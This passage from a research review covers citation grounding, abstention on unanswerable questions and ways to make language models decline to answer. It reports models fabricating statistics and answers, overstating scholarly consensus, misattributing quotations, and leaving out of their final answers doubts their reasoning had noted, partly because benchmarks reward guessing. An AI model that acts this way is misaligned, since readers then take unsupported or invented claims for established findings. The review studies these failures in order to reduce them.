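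Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors enter in three leading open-source systems, in which some agents search, others take notes, and an orchestrator writes or assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Only about 31% of AI-Q's errors and 11% of MS-Agent's were hallucinations, meaning statements that went beyond what the agent had been given. Most of these two systems' other errors were faults in the citations themselves, and MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

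Multiplying these figures, and assuming one error per failed sentence, suggests that roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences contained unsupported content, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. By this measure MS-Agent did better than AI-Q, although its citation recall was half as high.

In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from a single document were faulty, but 71% of the sentences that the note-taking agents wrote from several documents contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, and in a separate run they told it not to use uncited information. Each change alone raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

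These results complicate the case for grounding, because quick checks hardly help a reader spot an unsupported citation. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% of the claims were supported. Opening a link and finding a page on the right topic therefore raises the estimated chance that the claim is supported from 48% to only about 51%.

Giving the model real papers is still clearly better than relying on its memory. Readers can check a real source, and it often supports most of the claim. But readers who have learned to distrust chatbots' references may check less carefully once the links work.

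### A test on 102 articles about a weather pattern

Most of these evaluations look at one answer at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process of writing a review, on a subject where they knew what the review should contain. The subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. In 2025 David Schultz and two co-authors had published a review of all 102 articles they had found that use the term. Only 18 discuss the plume substantially, and the other 84 mention it in passing. The review's main finding was that authors use the term for different things.

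The first task was to find the articles. No tool found half of them:

- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42.
- ChatGPT Deep Research found 40.
- Gemini Deep Research named 16, and reported another 19 without naming them.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 15.
- Claude's web interface found 7.

Together the tools found 57 articles. Limited access explains much of the shortfall. Claude Code initially found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals, although most were free to read, because the society's website blocked its automated requests. After the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Many older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, so a text search can't find the phrase in them. The tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020, compared with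 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

Search recall was thus about 41% for Codex without a login and 80% with one. If there is an even chance before searching that some paper fills a supposed gap, the chance after an empty search is still 37% without a login and 16% with one. Real searches for gaps are harder, because here the tools had the exact phrase to look for.

For the remaining tasks, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads, received all 102 articles. They first built a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation. Then each wrote a synthesis on ten themes, with a source and page for every claim and no outside knowledge. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written each synthesis. Reviewer A was Schultz, and reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not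 worked on the original review.

| | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 65 | 66 | 34 |
| Word-for-word quotations in the database | 94 of 101 | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 |
| Articles cited in the synthesis | 41 | 27 | 79 |
| Veracity, reviewers A and B | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.7, 3.8 | 4.3, 3.6 |
| Insight, reviewers A and B | 3.4, 2.3 | 3.2, 2.4 | 4.2, 2.5 |
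| Average of all criteria, reviewers A and B | 3.7, 2.8 | 3.3, 2.9 | 4.3, 2.8 |

The tools copied text well but were bad at judging it. Although all three identified the 18 substantial articles, they also classified many passing mentions as discussions of the plume. A review based on their databases would greatly overstate how much research there is on the plume.

The syntheses contained no invented references, but they had subtler errors. Both direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis were misattributed. It credited one to a 2024 article, with a page number that the article does not have. The quoted sentence comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript and does not appear in the article. Presumably the model reproduced the comment from its training data. This fits a finding by van Dort and Heuss, which Al Kalbani and colleagues cite, that a model can attach a citation to a statement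 that did not come from the cited passage.

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The claim would pass a support check because the cited article makes it. All three tools also overstated how far the literature agrees, although the prompt forbade claiming a consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate. NotebookLM's synthesis referred to "absolute consensus".

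The ratings don't establish which tool is best, because the reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. Each tool also ran only once, on one topic. The prompt may partly explain the low scores for insight, since it penalised unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation.

### The gaps the tools proposed

The last of the ten themes was what research is still missing. NotebookLM listed four gaps, including the poor understanding of storms that start overnight, and attributed all of them to the articles. Codex inferred its gaps by comparing articles. Its proposals included defining the plume properly, tracing the origin of the air across many events, and studying plumes that produced no storms. Claude Code separated the gaps stated in the articles from those it had inferred. Its inferred gaps included the lack of a test for whether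 an event is a Spanish plume, and the lack of a check on how well forecasters predict such events.

Reviewer A rated Claude's answer highest and NotebookLM's lowest, saying that Claude's stayed closest to the topic and was the only one to explain where its gaps came from. The reviewer also thought all three tools drifted into problems much larger than the Spanish plume, such as how to model small-scale cloud processes. Reviewer B rated the three answers about equally and found NotebookLM's "fine, but quite uninsightful".

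Codex and Claude came close to the recommendations in the 2025 review, which also calls for a consistent definition, calculations of where the air comes from, and studies of plumes without storms. That is a good result, but the review had been public for more than a year, so the models may have seen it in training. Agreement with the review also doesn't establish that the gaps are real. The newest of the 102 articles dates from 2023, and Schultz and colleagues had collected only articles that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume", so the tools would not have received a study that used another name for the same air.

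## Do models recognise a question the literature cannot answer?

Some questions have no answer in the literature, however well a model searches and cites. This can happen in at least five ways. The examples below use the turbine-noise case again, and all the papers and findings are invented.

| Why there is no answer | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| No study exists | How many months of life does turbine noise cost a barn owl? | Says that a search found no study that followed individual owls, and where it looked |
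| The studies conflict | Does the noise make owls hunt less? Two studies found a drop and two equally good ones found none. | Gives both results and any likely reason for the difference |
| The supplied papers lack the detail | How loud was it at Okoro's roosts? The paper gives distances but no sound levels. | Says that this paper doesn't report it, though another might |
| The premise is false | Why did Okoro withdraw the 2016 paper? | Says that Okoro didn't withdraw it |
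| The question is underspecified | Is turbine noise harmful? | Asks which animals, distances and kinds of harm the student means |

A model can establish that the supplied papers lack a detail by reading them, whereas "no study exists" is a claim about the whole literature. Answering "I don't know" would avoid a false answer in every row, but it wouldn't tell the student whether to design a new study or find another paper.

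The reading test SQuAD 2.0 (2018) included questions that its designers had altered, for example by swapping a name, so that the accompanying Wikipedia passage no longer answered them. QASPER (2021), a similar test, uses research papers. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) counts about a tenth of QASPER's questions as unanswerable from the paper.

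### AbstentionBench

A much broader test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. The unanswerable ones fall into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
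- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a key detail;
- the question itself could mean several things.

In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted all but the final sentence, which leaves a word problem without its numbers.

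*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the parts of the benchmark into six scenarios, none of which covers studies that conflict. It assigns thirteen parts to missing context, more than to the other five scenarios combined, so an average over the datasets mostly reflects that scenario.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. This judge was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between the tested models are not reliable.

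Models abstained on nearly every unanswerable question in one dataset of known unknowns and almost none in MediQ, a set of clinical cases, with other datasets in between. The leading models handled only one scenario well, questions with unknown answers. That is mildly encouraging for literature questions, but the student's question about months of life looks just like one that somebody has answered, which may not be true of the benchmark's questions. Versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

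### Reasoning can make it worse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, although the extra steps might be expected to help a model notice missing information. It was also lower on maths and science questions, the reasoning models' speciality.

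The models often invented the missing context. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts that their final answers left out. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. They suspect that the training reward is responsible. If training rewards only correct solutions, and every training problem has one, a model is never rewarded for responding that a problem can't be solved.

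Two open models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and results for o1 at different levels of effort were mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also found that more reasoning lowered abstention across the GPT-5.4 family. However, it tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each with an image, and these differ greatly from literature questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Training that rewarded efficient reasoning improved abstention, so reasoning does not inherently reduce it.

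### Do the models know?

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens during the reasoning. Five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were given maths problems made unsolvable by edits such as deleting a condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the weakest model abstained on only 17% of the problems and the best on 54%. On a second set, which had simpler word problems, the models abstained on 31% to 82%.

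When the model failed, it either made up the missing detail and finished the calculation, or never finished. For example, one problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The model wrote that information might be missing, then asked whether ⊗ was associative, then returned to the wording of the problem, and continued like this until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

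Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models had registered the problem:

1. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an answer at once. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone round in circles, it could correctly abstain at one of these points. The share was lower, but still notable, where it had made up an answer.
2. At the same points, they asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable. It often gave the right reason.
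3. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end.

The first test gives each model many chances to say "I don't know", and the second is weak because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. The probes are better evidence, although they were trained on artificially edited problems and may partly detect signs of the editing. "Err knowingly" is therefore a little strong, but the models clearly contained information about solvability that they didn't use. Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the first word of a reply, before any reasoning.

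When a model failed to abstain, it had given "I don't know" a lower probability at the interruptions than when it abstained, so the signal may have been too weak to stop it from answering.

In this study, larger models abstained more in the two families that included more than one size. This differs from AbstentionBench's result for Llama. One possible reason is that the prompt explicitly allowed abstention, and larger models may be better at following such an instruction.

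### Premises that a model can use

Unlike a missing detail, a false premise gives a model something to work with. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested how much this matters by adding an unsupported premise to questions about maths word problems. Some premises were useless for the calculation. Asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. Other premises supplied a usable number. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42, without mentioning that the problem gave no such price.

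Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters labelled the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. The difference was smaller in the larger models but didn't disappear.

Madiraju notes that the models may have been reasoning conditionally, since people often ask "what if" questions and nobody had told the models to reject new premises. The premises were also unsupported rather than known to be false. In a literature review, though, a conditional answer can look like a finding. If a student asks how many fewer chicks owls raise "given that noise cuts their hunting by 12%", the model may base its calculation on the 12% even though no paper reports that number. The premise might also come from a retrieved web page or another program, and the student may never see it.

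Models differ greatly in how they handle plainly false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 false-premise questions, such as ones about things that don't exist. The model made up answers to 69% of them. In the study's comparisons, the rates for three other small models were between about 7% and 26%. The on-device model also declined only one of 150 answerable questions, so it was very willing to answer in general.

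### Taking away the evidence

Wen and colleagues varied the evidence given to six models answering questions from SQuAD 2.0 and three scientific datasets, PubMedQA, BioASQ and QASPER. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when unsure. Each question came with its original passage, no passage, a passage from another question chosen at random, or both the original and the random passage.

GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study, replied "unanswerable" at these rates:

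| Questions | Original passage | No passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 84% | 67% | 100% |
| PubMedQA, answer "yes" or "no" | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| PubMedQA, answer "maybe" | 38% | 92% | 100% |
| BioASQ, answerable | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| QASPER, answerable | 41% | 98% | 94% |

Models usually abstained more often when given an unrelated passage than when given no passage. Answering without a passage isn't always a mistake, because a model may remember the fact, particularly if it comes from Wikipedia.

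The unrelated passages also overstate how well the models would do in practice. When a search misses the right paper, it normally returns other papers on the same subject. The unanswerable SQuAD questions resemble this case, since the original passage is on topic but lacks the answer. With that passage, GPT-4o abstained on 84% of the questions and the older GPT-3.5 on only 53%. With an unrelated passage, both abstained on more than 99% of the same questions.

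The models failed in a worse way on BioASQ, where every question has a yes-or-no answer. When given an unrelated passage, they tended to answer "no" instead of "unanswerable". A student could be told that a drug doesn't prevent strokes when the model has only failed to find a relevant trial.

PubMedQA comes closest to testing whether models recognise inconclusive evidence. Its questions come from the titles of biomedical papers, and Wen and colleagues treated those with the answer "maybe" as unanswerable. Given the original passage, GPT-4o abstained on 38% of the "maybe" questions and 30% of the others, but there were only about 50 "maybe" questions, so the difference could be chance. The other five models abstained at quite different rates from one another, but each abstained about as often on the "maybe" questions as on the others.

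### Splitting a claim into conditions

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, keep the evidence fixed and build the decision to abstain into the system. Take the invented claim that turbine noise lowers breeding success in barn owls:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions, for example that owls near turbines raise fewer young and that noise is the cause. It marks the critical ones.
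2. A separate, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence implies the condition, and the probability that it contradicts it. The system keeps the highest value of each.
3. Fixed thresholds turn these values into a label: supported, contradicted or missing evidence.
4. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information".
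5. The system takes the difference between the two probabilities for each critical condition, ignoring the sign, and uses the largest difference as its confidence. If this falls below a chosen level, it withholds the verdict.

They ran the system with six language models, including GPT-5.2, on PubMedQA and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence. On SciFact, about 60% of verdicts were wrong when the system gave one for every claim, and about 51% were wrong when it withheld the 20% with the lowest confidence. On PubMedQA, withholding 20% of the answers slightly raised the error rate for all six models. GPT-4o-mini's, for instance, rose from 51.5% to 56%.

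Abdaljalil and colleagues report larger gains when the system answers fewer questions, and conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of model. However, the same small model judged the evidence in every run, so the six language models had little chance to differ. The confidence score may contribute to the trouble with PubMedQA. One condition with clear evidence is enough for high confidence, and on that dataset one supported critical condition is also enough for a "yes", as long as the evidence contradicts none of the others.

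When the researchers removed the evidence check in the SciFact test, the system defaulted to a noncommittal verdict every time and scored 100%. When they forced it to give definite verdicts, it scored 0%. Both scores are possible only if "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim in the test. The full system therefore gave a definite verdict on roughly 60% of the claims, although by those labels the evidence settled none of them.

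### Matching the experts' doubts

Systematic reviews provide a more realistic test, because the reviewers have already decided what the studies can't settle. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The answer can also be "insufficient data", meaning that the reviewers found no study of the comparison or too little data to analyse, or "uncertain effect", meaning that they analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion.

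The models received the relevant studies, in full or as abstracts. For questions with insufficient data, these studies came close to answering the question but didn't, such as a trial that compared the right two treatments but measured a different outcome. Such studies are much more like real search results than random passages are.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the reviewers were less certain of the evidence and when fewer of the individual studies supported the final answer. Reasoning models were not consistently better than the others. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models were overconfident and that none was sceptical enough of low-quality findings. The decline in accuracy alone doesn't establish overconfidence, because an expert would also find weak and conflicting evidence harder. A second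 team of reviewers might also not have matched every conclusion.

### Failing to recall is a different problem

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has newer figures on a related ability. Its AA-Omniscience test, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025), penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. It also measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, which the company calls the hallucination rate.

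Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and Google's at high effort.

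These rates are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. The rates also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September before the company updated the questions, gives Argon's rate as 15%.

Knowing more facts does not make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for factual knowledge, behind Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The two Gemini models had low guessing rates, which shows that a leading model can be much more cautious.

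But every question in this test has a known answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes inherently unanswerable questions from well-posed ones that a particular model will get wrong. A model should give the year of Okoro's paper if it can do so correctly, and otherwise abstain. Every model should abstain when asked how many months turbine noise takes off an owl's life, because nobody knows.

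The two cases also need different evidence. To avoid guessing the year, a model needs some indication of what it has memorised, and a search can supply the answer if it hasn't memorised it. To say that nobody has measured the owls' loss of life, it needs information about the literature, and a search that finds nothing doesn't fully settle whether anyone has. If the studies conflict, the model may have memorised all of them perfectly and still answer wrongly by choosing a side.

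A low guessing rate is only weak evidence that a model will recognise an unanswerable literature question. Avoiding guesses and recognising such questions may well be related, since both require a willingness to decline, but no model in AbstentionBench was consistently best across the datasets.

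## How can a model be made to abstain when it should?

Most tests of language models count correct answers and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better choice under this scoring whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

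Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which grades replies to real users, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. In a later run, the prompt told both models always to make their best guess. The newer model then scored higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, which shows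 that it had ranked lower in the first run because it abstained.

### A price on errors

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let an error cost *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

Suppose the penalty *L* for a wrong reference is 3 and a model is 60% confident in a reference. Answering scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should leave the reference out. With this penalty, it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

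The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident in its references when only half are correct would still give them under the rule, and would lose an average of one point per reference.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question. They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from late 2025, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

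Each arrow in the table points from the result without the check to the result with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, since the score at a penalty of 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong.

| Model | Correct, scoring unstated | Wrong, scoring unstated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
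| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring wasn't stated, the check cut errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check improved every model's score at every penalty once the scoring was stated. However, abstaining can't raise accuracy, so at a penalty of zero the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

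The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it attempted.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Smaller models may hardly respond to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave trivia questions with a stated threshold to twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised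 from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more.

Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. The threshold still made little difference. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, compared the given probability with the threshold, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about three points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the risk of an error, because the model may only be reacting to the words "I abstain".

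Evidence is mixed on whether leading models respond to penalties stated in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that such penalties have effectively no influence on them, and Moon cites a similar finding from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond. They may be better at this than earlier models, or the prompts may have helped by offering a reward for abstaining and stating the threshold.

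Permission to abstain isn't enough for every model either. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". Still, 34% of the replies assigned the species a category. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. Asking about an invented species is quite similar to asking what the fictitious Varga and Lindqvist found about owls.

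Models seem to have a default confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would be right if the penalty for an error were about 0.6 points. It is much too low for someone who would rather have no reference than a false one.

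### Agreement between samples

Most techniques for better abstention don't rely on the model to apply a rule. The simplest is the consistency check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes two more elaborate versions of this check. SelfCheckGPT compares a passage with other passages that the model wrote independently. Semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

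Suppose a model asked for the author of a paper gives the right name half the time, one particular wrong name 30% of the time, and a different wrong name each remaining time. Two samples will agree on the right name 25% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time. If the model answers only when the two samples agree, the share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 74%, but it gives the right name only half as often. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, its average score improves from −1 to −0.02, still slightly below the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

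A method that looks only for disagreement between samples cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, however many samples are taken. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Such a method can also wrongly flag a real reference, since a model may vary the author list of a paper it has only partly memorized.

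### Confidence thresholds

A system can also give each answer a confidence score and withhold the answers below a cut-off. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A *risk–coverage curve* plots risk at each level of coverage. Suppose a model lists twenty references from most to least confident. The first five are real, the first ten include one fabrication, and the whole list includes eight. The risk is then 0% at 25% coverage, 10% at 50% and 40% at full coverage. If the confidence scores were unrelated to whether the references were real, the risk would stay near 40% however short the list.

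Terven and colleagues compared two sources of confidence for answers by Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One was the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, which they converted into a probability using 500 questions with known answers. The other was a separate selector, a copy of the model that they trained on 8,000 of its answers, each labelled right or wrong. They averaged the results over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%.

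On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions (coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%) and made fewer mistakes (risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%). On a second trivia set, NQ-Open, it cut risk from 64% to 43% but still scored lower than abstaining on every question would. The researchers had set up both methods on TriviaQA and didn't readjust them for NQ-Open.

Moon found the same problem. At a threshold of 75%, a cut-off calibrated on TriviaQA scored lower on PopQA, another trivia set, than abstaining on every question would have. A cut-off calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but this did much less harm. Developers who filter references by confidence could face this too. They would probably calibrate on well-known papers, which are easy to label, and a cut-off that suits those may be far too lenient for obscure ones.

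Abdaljalil and colleagues report that, for scientific claims, withholding enough of the least certain verdicts often halved the error rate. The area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) was about 0.22 on SciFact and 0.39 to 0.46 on PubMedQA. The SciFact figure deserves little weight because there appears to be a problem with that test's labels.

### Guarantees from a calibration set

With *conformal prediction*, a developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and calculates the cut-off that achieves it. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes how this works for factual answers:

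1. The system splits an answer into separate claims and scores how likely each is to be true.
2. It does the same for a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each of these, it records the highest score that any false claim received.
3. It sorts the recorded scores and picks a cut-off. With 99 calibration questions and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score.
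4. It deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the cut-off. If nothing remains, it has in effect abstained.

The guarantee holds if the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, because its highest-scoring false claim is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that this claim scores no higher than the cut-off, so that the system deletes it and every other false claim.

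Real questions often break that assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that with a small Llama model as the scorer, the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration questions came from a different source. The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing their temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, or the numerical precision of their stored parameters. Reliability was substantially lower than tests with matching settings had suggested.

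Even when a guarantee holds, it can also cover less than it appears to. Terven and colleagues distinguish the chance that a system gives a wrong answer to a question from the share of its given answers that are wrong. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit on the first measure, because only 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, but its error rate on the second would be 50%.

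Deleting claims one by one causes a further problem in scientific text, where a conclusion may depend on a claim that the filter has removed. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that keeps a claim only if it also keeps the steps that support it. This requires a correct map of which claims depend on which, and such a map may not exist in practice.

### Training a model to decline

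Models can be trained to decide when to abstain. R-Tuning builds training examples around the limits of what a model appears to know and teaches it to express uncertainty beyond them. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the rewarded ones. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error receives a fixed penalty. Training with different penalties produced models with different degrees of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. Separate models, each trained with one penalty, did better than a single model that had to adjust to whichever penalty was stated.

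Terven and colleagues also tried four variants of reinforcement learning. With only a threshold in the prompt, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training, the models answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of their answers were wrong. But even the highest-scoring variant scored lower than the untrained model with a calibrated cut-off. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't establish which variant was best.

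Part of the difficulty may be that this kind of training compares the reward for each response with the average for other responses to the same question. Terven and colleagues' scoring deducts *t* points for every answer and adds 1 point if the answer is correct. If all the sampled responses are answers, the deduction is the same for each, so it cancels out in the comparison and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

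Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. Training at four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the added sentence undid that model's caution too. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure isn't universal. Still, a user who asks for a short list of references might switch off the caution without noticing.

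### A gate outside the model

An output gate is a separate program that blocks an answer with too little support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one from three measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

*A* is the agreement between three samples, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55.

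Hintsanen tested it on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. The gate passed every answer to the answerable questions, but it failed badly on conflicting evidence. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one side, and the gate passed seven of the ten answers. All three measurements looked acceptable because the models consistently gave the same answer and its words appeared in one of the sources. A literature review that reports one side of a dispute with accurate citations would pass for the same reason.

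Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient had the opposite weakness. Neither GPT-4o model then gave an unsupported answer, but each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With both the instruction and the gate, the models behaved correctly in 96% to 98% of cases, although the instruction alone did just as well for the two GPT-4o models. The gate was more useful with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. On 100 further questions with no supplied text, that model followed the instruction only 62 times, and the gate blocked the other 38 answers. That test counted every answer as an error, even a true one, so it did not measure accuracy.

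A citation checker can look up each reference in a database and hold back any without a matching record. For references, this works much better than comparing samples, because a database entry is stronger evidence than three samples that agree. The model can also search again and replace the missing reference, so the reader may lose nothing. The checker would still pass real works that don't support the claims they are cited for, and invented works that have entered the databases.

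### When is abstaining worth it?

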